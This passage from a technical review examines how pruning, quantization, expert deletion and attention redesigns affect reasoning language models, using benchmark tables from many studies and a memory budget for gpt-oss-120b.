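| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 91.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| | 60% | 77.8 | 16.8 | 5.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50% | 89.2 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
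| | 60% | 74.3 | 16.4 | 9.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 50% | 79.3 | 13.1 | 7.6 |
| | 60% | 63.6 | 29.8 | 6.6 |

Almost all the additional failures at 60% sparsity are chains that never finish. At that sparsity, 41.4% of the 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished chains on MATH-500 had already stated the correct answer as a conclusion, typically after about 2,100 tokens, and the model then went on for some 14,000 more. These correct answers are better evidence that the models could still reason than the number of unfinished chains alone, since the models may fail to finish mainly on problems they would have got wrong anyway.

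The pruned models could still identify a good place to stop reasoning. When the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model at 60% sparsity the intact model's finished chains on MATH-500, it assigned a probability of 0.92 to the end-of-reasoning marker at the right point. Its own chains rarely reached that point because they kept repeating earlier text. On AIME 2025, a paragraph that repeated earlier text was followed by another repetition 33% of the time, compared with 3% in the intact model. At 70% sparsity, the probability of stopping at the right point fell to 0.04, so heavier pruning also damaged the ability to identify where to stop.

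It is less clear how much of the lost accuracy comes from this problem. If 41% of the unfinished chains in the table contained the answer, stopping them in time would recover about 7 of the 22 percentage points that the 7-billion-parameter model lost. Raising the length limit to 65,536 tokens cut the share of unfinished chains on AIME 2025 from 42.5% to 12.5% at 50% sparsity, but accuracy hardly changed. Most of the chains that finished late must therefore have ended in wrong answers.

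Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the stopping problem directly. They computed the average difference in the residual stream between continuations that finished and those that didn't, then added it at every token during generation. In the 14-billion-parameter model at 60% sparsity, this raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 44.0% to 47.1%, compared with 71.9% for the intact model. Training small adapters recovered more accuracy, especially in programming, but the training data came from the intact 14-billion-parameter model and could have taught the smaller models something new. The researchers conclude that moderate pruning mainly disrupts stopping, while heavier pruning also removes some ability to reason.

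A lower benchmark score is weak evidence that pruning removed a model's reasoning. Studies should also report how many answers the model finished and how many of its unfinished chains of thought contained the correct answer.

### Using attention heads to guide pruning

Wanda and SparseGPT try to preserve each matrix's output without measuring whether that output matters for the answer. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, measure this for attention heads. They disable one head $h$ at a time and record how much the loss $L$ rises on a sample of reasoning problems:

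$$\Delta(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{without } h} - L_{\text{intact}}\big]$$

They rescale these differences to an importance factor $I$ between 1 and 10, then score every weight as

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot I$$

and delete those with the lowest scores across the whole model. An attention weight takes the factor of its own head. Feed-forward weights don't belong to a head, so they all take the average factor of the heads in the same block. A weight of 0.02 in a block with an average factor of 3 is then as safe as a weight of 0.03 in a block with an average factor of 2.

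This assumes that a feed-forward layer matters where the attention layer beside it matters, which is doubtful. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most heads in layers 15 to 27 had scores near zero, so the method gives the feed-forward layers there little protection. But Nikankin and colleagues found some of Llama-3-8B's arithmetic neurons in those layers, and Nepal and colleagues found that mathematics depends on the feed-forward layer but hardly on attention in block 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

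The results are mixed. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in percent:

| Sparsity | GSM8K, Wanda | GSM8K, head-guided | ARC-Challenge, Wanda | ARC-Challenge, head-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| 10% | 59.5 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 74.2 |
| 20% | 72.1 | 65.4 | 43.9 | 70.8 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 30.1 |

Wanda's GSM8K score rose by nearly 13 points when the researchers doubled the sparsity, which is hard to explain except as noise or answer-format problems. Its 8.5% on ARC-Challenge is well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many answers were probably in the wrong format.

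Sheth and colleagues attribute the collapse at 50% sparsity to the crude feed-forward scores. This is plausible for Llama, but the same scores worked better in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which got 27.3% on GSM8K at 50% sparsity with them and 11.5% with Wanda. Neither is a reasoning model.

### What to measure when scoring importance

The scores also depend on which tokens the loss covers. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) compared two choices on GSM8K, the tokens of the final answer and the tokens of the reasoning before it. Although the final answer determines whether the model is right, the model has usually already stated it in the reasoning and only has to copy it. In DeepSeek's R1-distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the loss on answer tokens was 0.00065, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9%. Removing the chain of thought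 from the context raised the loss by 1.65, lowering the probability to about 19%.

Because the loss is so low, disabling most heads has almost no measurable effect on it. In each of the two R1-distilled models, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance. Ranking heads by these scores protects that head from pruning but leaves the others in nearly arbitrary order.

Mishra removed heads in order of importance on the reasoning tokens until accuracy fell to about half, then removed the same number using the answer-token ranking. The cost is the difference between the two in percentage points:

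| Model | Heads removed | Intact accuracy | Cost of scoring answer tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40 of 336 (12%) | 63.0 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44 of 336 (13%) | 74.0 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 118 of 784 (15%) | 71.2 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 118 of 784 (15%) | 91.2 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

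Pruning based on answer-token scores left the two small models with almost no correct answers. The results for both 7-billion-parameter models are unresolved. Mishra repeated the test only three times on each, and the results for the R1-distilled one ranged from a gain of 18.8 points to a loss of 22.8. Mishra had also predicted a larger accuracy loss where one head held more of the importance. The four models showed the opposite, if anything, but they are too few to settle the question.

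As Mishra removed heads, accuracy stayed near its original level and then dropped sharply. Removing 40 heads from the R1-distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model halved its accuracy, although those heads hold only about 16 million weights, or 1% of the model. When Lucas and colleagues set 40% of the weights in the same model to zero, it still scored 77.4% on MATH-500, down from 83.2%. The tests differ, but zeroing scattered weights evidently does far less harm per weight than removing whole heads. Part of the drop Mishra found may also come from unfinished answers, because Mishra allowed only 1,024 tokens per answer.

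The effect of removing a single attention head varies widely. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removing individual heads from an R1-distilled Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 3 points at layer 12 and less than 1 point at layer 30. In a preliminary test, Mishra removed only the top-ranked head from the R1-distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6%. Mishra draws no conclusion from this, since the model may need that head to write coherent text. In the 7-billion-parameter version, three heads were picked at random, and removing one of them also lowered accuracy by 45 points.

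### Neurons that matter only in groups

Mishra also scored the feed-forward neurons in the R1-distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Disabling one of its 250,880 neurons typically changed the loss by 0.000024, less than the measurement error of about 0.0001. Single-neuron rankings from two halves of the calibration data had a correlation of only 0.06. The correlation rose to 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100, the smallest size Mishra considers worth measuring.

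Adding up the effects of disabling single neurons doesn't give the effect of disabling them together. Mishra compared the two for 50 groups of 100 neurons. Disabling a whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the individual effects added up to a lower loss in all 50. Mishra concludes that the individual effects cancel out, but each is smaller than the measurement error, so a slight bias in the measurement could produce the same pattern.

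Finally, Mishra tried to separate the neurons and heads that matter for reasoning from those that matter for text in general, by subtracting their importance on matched text without reasoning. For heads, the resulting ranking differed from the ordinary one no more than it differed from itself when recalculated on other data. For neurons, Mishra disabled those at the top of each ranking and measured the rise in loss on reasoning tokens:

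| Share of neurons disabled | Highest general importance | Highest reasoning-specific importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 1.47 |

Disabling randomly chosen neurons raised the loss by at most 0.085. The neurons that matter most for reasoning are therefore largely the ones that matter for everything else, at least by this measure. The 0.70 rise came from disabling 1% of the neurons while leaving attention untouched, and it roughly halves the probability of a typical token in the chain. That is direct evidence that feed-forward layers also contribute to written reasoning.

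### Cutting attention and feed-forward layers separately

No study seems to have pruned attention and feed-forward weights separately at equal sparsity in a reasoning model. The closest is *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (Lim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), which compares cuts of about 1.5 billion parameters to Qwen3-14B. Some of the cuts remove whole layers, and others make every layer narrower. Scores are in percent:

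| What the cut removes | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.2 | 62.3 |
| Whole attention layers | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Part of every attention layer | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Whole feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Part of every layer, a quarter of it from attention | 43.3 | 53.2 |
| Part of every feed-forward layer | 62.2 | 55.4 |

Narrowing the feed-forward layers is clearly the best of these options for saving memory. But Qwen3-14B has about 2.5 billion attention parameters and 10.7 billion feed-forward parameters, so removing the same number of parameters takes out 59% of attention and 14% of the feed-forward layers. Few models would still work after losing more than half of either.

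The combined cut allows a fairer comparison because it removes about 15% of the attention weights and 10% of the feed-forward weights. It lowered the AIME score by 29 points, while removing 14% of the feed-forward weights alone lowered it by 10. If the two effects add up, the attention weights account for at least 19 of the 29 points, so attention was more sensitive for the fraction removed. This is a rough estimate from 30 problems, and the difference on GPQA is only 2 points. The researchers also narrowed attention by cutting into every head, which may do more harm than removing the least useful heads.

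Pruning attention also did more damage at high sparsity in an experiment without reasoning benchmarks. In *Probe Pruning* (2025), removing 20% of attention or 20% of the feed-forward layers had similar effects. At 60%, the model scored 42.2% on HellaSwag after attention pruning and 55.3% after feed-forward pruning. This is consistent with the finding that models can lose several late attention layers, because cutting deeply into all the attention layers also damages the ones a model needs. To remove 1.5 billion parameters as whole attention layers, Lim and colleagues had to delete 24 of the 40 in Qwen3-14B.

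Their own method narrows only the feed-forward layers in blocks that change the residual stream least. It scores neuron $j$ by the average squared size of what it adds to the layer's output,

$$s_j = \mathbb{E}\big[u_j^2\big]\,\|w_j\|^2$$

where $u_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ its column in the down matrix. This works for single neurons because it measures their output directly, rather than their tiny effect on the loss. The next table shows a larger cut, about 28% of the feed-forward weights in Qwen3-14B and an equivalent cut in the other two models, as a percentage of the original score lost:

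| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 21 | 31 | 6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| Magistral-Small | 67 | 29 | 19 |

If feed-forward layers mainly stored facts, pruning them should lower GPQA scores most, because GPQA depends more on knowledge. That happened only in Qwen3-14B. Magistral lost two-thirds of its AIME score even though its attention layers were intact and the calibration data consisted of AIME solutions.

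Arithmetic slips seem to explain only part of such losses. After a smaller cut, the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning-plus on AIME 2026 fell from 67.8% to 60.0%, while the share of its written equations that were correct fell from 96.4% to 94.8%. Another pruning method lowered accuracy to 50.0%, with 94.1% of equations still correct.

The choice of calibration text had an even larger effect. In three separate runs, Lim and colleagues removed about 22% of Qwen3-14B's feed-forward weights and left attention unchanged, using different text each time to choose which neurons to remove. The pruned model scored 64.4% on AIME 2025 when the text was the model's own reasoning, 22.2% when it was only the problems, and 0% when it was Wikipedia articles. An engineer who treated the feed-forward layers as a store of facts and calibrated on an encyclopedia would therefore have left the model unable to solve these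 problems.

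## Quantization experiments and what released models compress

Storing weights at four bits instead of 16 shrinks a model by about three quarters. This saves more space than deleting half the weights, and it usually harms reasoning less. Several developers of large open models now quantize them before release and choose which layers to keep at higher precision.

### Rounding a group of weights

A quantizer divides each matrix into small groups of weights and gives each group a scale $s$. It stores each weight $w_i$ as a whole number $q_i$, and the model computes with $\hat w_i$:

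$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{q_{\max}}, \qquad q_i = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right), \qquad \hat w_i = s\,q_i$$

With four bits, the whole numbers can run from −7 to 7, and with three bits from −3 to 3. For a group of four weights whose largest is −0.70, the scale is 0.1 at four bits and about 0.23 at three:

| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Value used | Stored at 3 bits | Value used |
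|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.23 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.70 | −3 | −0.70 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At three bits, 0.12 and 0.33 round to the same number. One unusually large weight also reduces the precision of the other weights that share its scale. If −0.70 were −2.80, the four-bit scale would be 0.4, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would round to zero. Smaller groups limit this error to fewer weights, but each group has to store its own scale. With 32 weights and an 8-bit scale per group, four-bit weights take 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits each.

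Rounding each weight to the nearest value needs no sample text. Two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, do better by using sample text as calibration data. As GPTQ rounds weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far, much as SparseGPT does after deleting a weight. AWQ scales up the weights that multiply large inputs, so that rounding changes them less. In quantization-aware training, developers continue training with the rounding in place, which lets all the weights adapt to it.

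### One matrix at three bits

In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) compressed DeepSeek-R1 and four models distilled from it. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on AIME 2024, FOLIO (logical deduction) and Temporal Sequences (working out from a timeline when someone was free). The 8-billion-parameter model was pruned with a different method from the other two pruned models.

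| Model | Original | 4-bit GPTQ | 3-bit GPTQ | Half the weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.8 | 81.2 | 72.6 | 64.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.2 | 83.0 | 72.5 | 66.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65.2 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 49.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.8 | 60.7 | 38.4 | – |

The two small models lost 6 or 7 points at four bits with GPTQ but almost nothing with AWQ. The full R1 tolerated much heavier quantization. A version with most of its expert weights at about 2.5 bits scored 84.8%, against 83.1% for the original, though the researchers ran each only once.

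They then asked which matrices matter most. GPT-4o marked the passages in which a model backtracks, expresses uncertainty, tests an example or adds a fact. For each matrix, the researchers took its average output on one kind of passage, subtracted its average output on all text, and rescaled the difference to get a direction $\tilde u$. The matrix's importance for that behaviour is about

$$I \approx \frac{1}{|D|}\left|\,\sum_{p \in D} \tilde u^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(p)}{\partial a}\right|$$

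where $D$ is the set of outputs that contain such passages, $a$ is the matrix's output and $L(p)$ is the loss on passage $p$. A high score means that a small push along $\tilde u$ would noticeably change how likely the model is to write these passages.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the feed-forward up matrix of the last block came first. To check the ranking, the researchers rounded single matrices to three bits and left everything else alone:

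| Matrix at 3 bits | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| Up, last block | 20.0 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 48.9 |
| Gate, last block | 33.3 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 54.2 |
| Up, second-to-last block | 33.3 | 70.0 | 64.4 | 55.9 |
| Up, first block | 6.7 | 64.5 | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| Value, last block | 43.3 | 68.0 | 79.6 | 63.6 |

Rounding the top-ranked matrix, which is in the last block and holds 0.7% of the weights, lowered average accuracy by 16.3 percentage points, a quarter of the original figure. This is good evidence against the idea that feed-forward weights are safe to compress, but weaker evidence for the ranking, because rounding the first block's up matrix did nearly as much damage even though it ranked lowest of all 32 up matrices. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first block's very low AIME result to chance, and in three further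 AIME tests the last block's matrix was the more sensitive of the two.

The crude rounding probably accounts for much of the damage. The model scored 20.0% on AIME with only the top-ranked matrix rounded to four bits, but 42.2%, the same as the original, when GPTQ was used to quantize the whole model to four bits. The last block is also a special case, because no later block can correct its errors before the model outputs a token. The damaged model produced a lot of gibberish, so it may have lost the ability to write fluently as much as the ability to reason.

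The test supports only a weak comparison with attention because the value matrix is the only attention matrix it includes, and that matrix is 14 times smaller than the up matrix. Zhang and colleagues present their result as a complement to Shao and Wu's claim about the output projection, but they did not round an output projection. In the base model, before distillation, the last block's output projection had the highest importance for expressing uncertainty, and the up matrix was not among the top three in that block.

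Finally, they quantized the same model to three bits with AWQ and restored the last block's three feed-forward matrices to 16 bits. Average accuracy rose 6.57 points, from 46.0% to 52.6%, recovering about a third of the accuracy lost to quantization. Those matrices hold about 2% of the weights, so restoring them adds less than 0.3 bits per weight on average. That is little extra storage for the gain, but they didn't test adding the same number of bits to attention, so the result doesn't show that the feed-forward matrices are the best place for the extra bits.

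### Does knowledge go first?

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that pruning and distillation cost a model more knowledge than reasoning. Their knowledge test is MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions that the models had to answer from memory. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct one. These are the results of pruning R1-Distill-Llama-70B with SparseGPT:

| Sparsity | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | MuSiQue (F1) |
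|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 21.8 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 21.4 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 12.8 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 6.4 |

The conclusion holds at 40% sparsity, where the model lost 37% of its MuSiQue score but only 10% of its AIME score. It no longer holds for mathematics at 50% sparsity, where the model lost more than half its score. The FOLIO score fell least throughout, but guessing among the three possible answers would still get about a third right.

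The researchers attribute the early loss to the number of weights, so they recommend quantization for tasks that need knowledge. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well, because three-bit GPTQ deletes no weights but still lowered the same model's MuSiQue score by 45% and its AIME score by 29%. Knowledge seems to be easily lost under both methods, at least in this model. The loss was much smaller at four bits.

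The case for distillation relies largely on a comparison of two models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasons slightly better than R1-Distill-Llama-70B but scores only 11.0 on MuSiQue, against 21.6. The smaller model can store fewer facts, which agrees with what Jelassi and colleagues found about storage in small models. But the two models also come from different families and were trained on different data. When the researchers gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B relevant documents, its score rose from 3.6 to 13.5, above the 32-billion-parameter model's score without documents. They take this as a sign that the 7-billion-parameter model had kept its multi-hop reasoning, though it still gave the exact answer to only 2% of the questions.

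### Attention and feed-forward weights at the same precision

Other studies compare the two kinds of layer more directly but don't test long reasoning. *QAM-W* (2026) quantized Mistral-7B-Instruct to four bits, first in the feed-forward layers alone and then in attention as well. With GPTQ, perplexity rose by 0.9% when only the feed-forward layers were quantized and by 1.43% when both were. With AWQ, it rose by 1.8% and 2.88%. Attention has less than a quarter as many weights as the feed-forward layers in this model, so if the two effects add up, rounding an attention weight raises perplexity about two and a half times as much as rounding a feed-forward weight.

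Within attention, the value matrices appear to be the most sensitive to rounding. *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity* (2026) rounded one attention matrix at a time in nine models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. In seven of them, value matrices accounted for 38% to 51% of the total rise in perplexity. Among matrices of the same type, the size of the rounding error usually explained less than 10% of the differences in harm, so an engineer can't find the sensitive matrices just by looking for the largest errors.

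The gap widens at very low precision. *MODE* (2026), which studies mixture-of-experts models that also read images, reports that two-bit experts noticeably lower accuracy, while two-bit attention makes the models collapse. Keeping attention at four bits avoids most of the loss. The paper attributes the difference to attention running on every token, while each expert runs on only some. That explanation is incomplete, because every token still passes through some two-bit experts in every block. Errors in queries and keys may do more damage because the softmax exponentiates them, or errors from several experts may partly cancel.

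Attention weights seem more sensitive than feed-forward weights, weight for weight, which agrees with the rough estimate from Lim and colleagues' pruning of Qwen3-14B. This doesn't show that reasoning happens in the attention layers, because perplexity on ordinary text would rise in the same way if attention mattered equally for everything the model does.

### The weights that developers round

OpenAI post-trained its gpt-oss models with the expert weights at 4.25 bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, also has four-bit expert weights. Moonshot used quantization-aware training because reasoning models write such long answers that quantization often harms them badly. It reports a roughly twofold speed-up and gives all its benchmark scores for the four-bit version. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the model's files take up 594 GB,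 compared with 1.03 TB for the earlier Kimi K2.

Kimi K3 follows the same approach, with four-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward. According to SemiAnalysis, the exempt parts include attention, the output matrix, the shared experts and the one ordinary feed-forward layer. Moonshot AI therefore treats the routed experts differently from the rest of the model, rather than separating attention from feed-forward layers. The routed experts hold about 97% of the parameters and get four bits. Everything else runs on every token but is small, so keeping it at high precision adds little to the model's size.

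NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use four-bit arithmetic even during pretraining. They keep only a few attention layers and replace the rest with Mamba-2 layers, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company left the attention matrices at 16 bits to preserve the fidelity of those few layers. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the output matrices of the Mamba layers use eight bits because four-bit rounding had turned many of their values into zeros in smaller models. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the last 16 of 108 layers are also exempt from four-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA says it did this to keep training stable, but the choice also fits the sensitivity that Zhang and colleagues measured in the last block. Ultra's training loss stayed within 0.4% of a 16-bit run on average.

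These choices are only weak evidence that reasoning happens in attention. Developers round the experts' weights because they take up most of the bytes, and then train the model until it works again. Good scores after such training show that a model can learn to reason with coarse expert weights, but not that the experts had no part in the reasoning.

Using 16-bit attention in a model also doesn't show that attention needs that precision. The four-bit models that Zhang and colleagues tested had no high-precision attention layers, and the larger ones reasoned about as well as the originals. *Attn-QAT* (2026) even performs the attention calculation itself in four bits. A simple version of the training failed, but the models matched 16-bit quality after two corrections to the gradient calculation.

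### A memory budget for gpt-oss-120b

The parameter counts that OpenAI published are enough to work out how much room is left. The calculation assumes 4.25 bits for all the feed-forward weights and 16 bits for the rest:

| Component | Parameters | Bits per weight | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 114.71B | 4.25 | 56.8 GiB |
| Attention layers | 0.96B | 16 | 1.8 GiB |
| Embedding matrices | 1.16B | 16 | 2.2 GiB |
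| Total | 116.83B | | 60.7 GiB |

The released files are 60.8 GiB, close to the estimate, so the model fits on one GPU with 80 GB. At 16 bits throughout, it would need 218 GiB and several GPUs.

Quantizing the attention weights to 4.25 bits as well would save 1.3 GiB, or 2% of the total. Deleting them altogether would save only 3%. Removing one more bit from each feed-forward weight would save 13.4 GiB, about ten times as much as quantizing attention. The key-value cache is also a better target than the attention weights. In the published configuration, half of the 36 attention layers attend to the whole text, each with eight key-value heads of dimension 64. At 16 bits per value, the cache for these layers takes 36 KiB per token, or 4.5 GiB for a single conversation of 131,072 tokens.

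Quantizing the attention weights from 16 to 4.25 bits would save almost no storage, but it could speed up generation. To produce one token for a single user, the GPU has to read the active weights from memory. The four active experts in each block take up about 1.9 GB across all blocks, the 16-bit attention weights another 1.9 GB, and the output matrix 1.2 GB. Quantizing attention would therefore cut the weight data read per token by 28%. The benefit shrinks on a busy server, where different users' tokens need different experts and the GPU reads many more of them at each step.

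### Deleting experts

If the bytes are in the experts, the next step is to delete some. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed a quarter or half of the experts in every layer, without any retraining. They score expert $j$ by

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\|f_j(x)\|$$

where $X_j$ is the set of calibration tokens that the router sends to the expert, $f_j(x)$ is the expert's output and $g_j(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. Because the average covers only tokens that use the expert, a rarely used specialist can still score highly. This matters a great deal. When the researchers deleted the least-used quarter of the experts in Kimi K2, its average score on programming problems fell from 63.1% to 28.4%. With the REAP score, it was 64.0%.

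| Model | Experts removed | Programming | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | none | 55.8 | 90.3 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| | 25% | 55.1 | 89.6 | 88.1 | 66.5 |
| | 50% | 54.1 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | none | 58.0 | 84.6 | 91.8 | 74.7 |
| | 25% | 58.5 | 83.9 | 92.0 | 67.4 |
| | 50% | 51.5 | 81.5 | 90.0 | 55.4 |

This is the reverse of what happened when He and colleagues dropped attention layers, which spared multiple-choice scores and hurt written mathematics. It is also what one would expect if experts mostly store knowledge. Qwen3-30B-A3B still solves nearly as many mathematics problems with half of its feed-forward storage removed. It also does as much computation per token as before, and mathematics seemed to depend on that computation in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments.

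But the calibration text biases the comparison. The researchers used mathematics problems to choose which experts to keep for the mathematics tests, and code to choose them for both the programming and the multiple-choice tests. When they used ordinary web text instead, programming scores fell sharply, to zero in some models. So programming depends on particular experts, and REAP had kept them because the sample contained code. Web text improved multiple-choice scores only slightly, so calibrating on code doesn't explain all of the loss on those tests. The multiple-choice tests also measure more than knowledge.

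Removing experts can hurt performance on written tasks. With half of its experts removed, Kimi K2 still fixed as many real software bugs as before, but its score for using tools over several turns of a conversation fell from 35.5% to 16.4%.

Lasby and colleagues also compared deletion with merging, which averages similar experts into one. After merging, the router can no longer vary the mix of the original experts from token to token. With the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B halved, one merging method scored 54.2% on multiple choice, compared with 50.3% for REAP, but only 72.8% on mathematics, compared with 85.7% for REAP. An engineer who tested only on multiple-choice questions would have picked the worse method for reasoning.

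### Replacing attention layers

Attention's main cost is the cache and the work of rereading it, so developers save there by changing the architecture. Linear attention, in its simplest form, replaces the growing list of keys and values with one matrix per head:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = M_t\, q_t$$

Each token adds to the matrix, and a query reads from it. In Kimi K3, each linear layer has 96 heads of dimension 128, so its memory holds about 1.6 million numbers however long the text is. Moonshot AI's version also updates old entries more selectively. Distinct tokens have to share the same space, so a query can no longer pick out any earlier token exactly.

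Kimi K3 uses such layers for 69 of its 93 attention layers. When Moonshot AI released the model in July 2026, it reported a score of 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, Kimi K3 scored 74.7%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. A strong reasoning model therefore doesn't need full attention in every block. We can't tell from these scores whether replacing full attention hurt performance, or by how much, because nobody has published a version of Kimi K3 with full attention throughout.

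MiniMax, another Chinese developer, by contrast moved from a mix of linear and full attention in MiniMax-Text-01 to full attention in all 62 layers of its later M2. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* says that the mixed design looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including MMLU and MATH, but showed "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks" at a larger scale. If accurate, this is the most direct report from practice that reasoning needs full attention, but the company published no scores for those tasks.

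It did publish figures for a related design. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with a hybrid in which some of the attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. The first four rows are from pretraining and the rest from after fine-tuning:

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
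| The same in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating with the help of a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The hybrid matched full attention on competition mathematics, which needs long chains of thought. It fell behind mainly on very long texts. The paper also mentions losses in multi-hop reasoning, but neither of its tables includes a test designed for it. MiniMax also returned to full attention because software for linear and sparse attention was less mature, and such models were sensitive to having their memory stored at low precision.

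Other developers got different results from similar designs. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that a hybrid with a window of only 128 tokens beat full attention on AIME, GPQA Diamond and programming problems. The hybrid's general scores dropped without a learned outlet for surplus attention, which in ordinary models goes to the first token. Such hybrids still need their full-attention layers. According to *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026), a model with only sliding windows loses the information about which problem it is solving once the question has moved outside the window.

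Theoretical work gives MiniMax's account some support. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) studies blocks that combine one full-attention layer with any number of recurrent layers, a family that includes linear attention. To compose functions, such a block needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as the square root of the input size, however many recurrent layers it has. The bound applies to a single block, but released hybrids stack many, so it doesn't determine how many full-attention layers are enough.

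By mid-2026 MiniMax had again replaced full attention, this time with a method that keeps exact lookup. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention layer used in the company's M3 model. A small scoring network picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each query and group of heads, and the layer then applies ordinary softmax attention to only those 2,048 tokens. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists sparse-attention releases from Qwen and LongCat, and DeepSeek uses a sparse design in V4.1-Flash.

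Lai and colleagues trained two models with 109 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, one with full attention and one with sparse attention. The sparse model scored 77.7% on GSM8K and 66.6% on BBH, while the full-attention model scored 76.2% and 67.7%. They also converted a full-attention model to sparse attention partway through training, trained it further on long texts, and tested it at 128,000 tokens. It scored 96.8% on a simple multi-hop lookup task, which requires following a chain of variable assignments through the text, compared with 97.8% for full attention. For each query, the layer selected less than 2% of the text to attend to.
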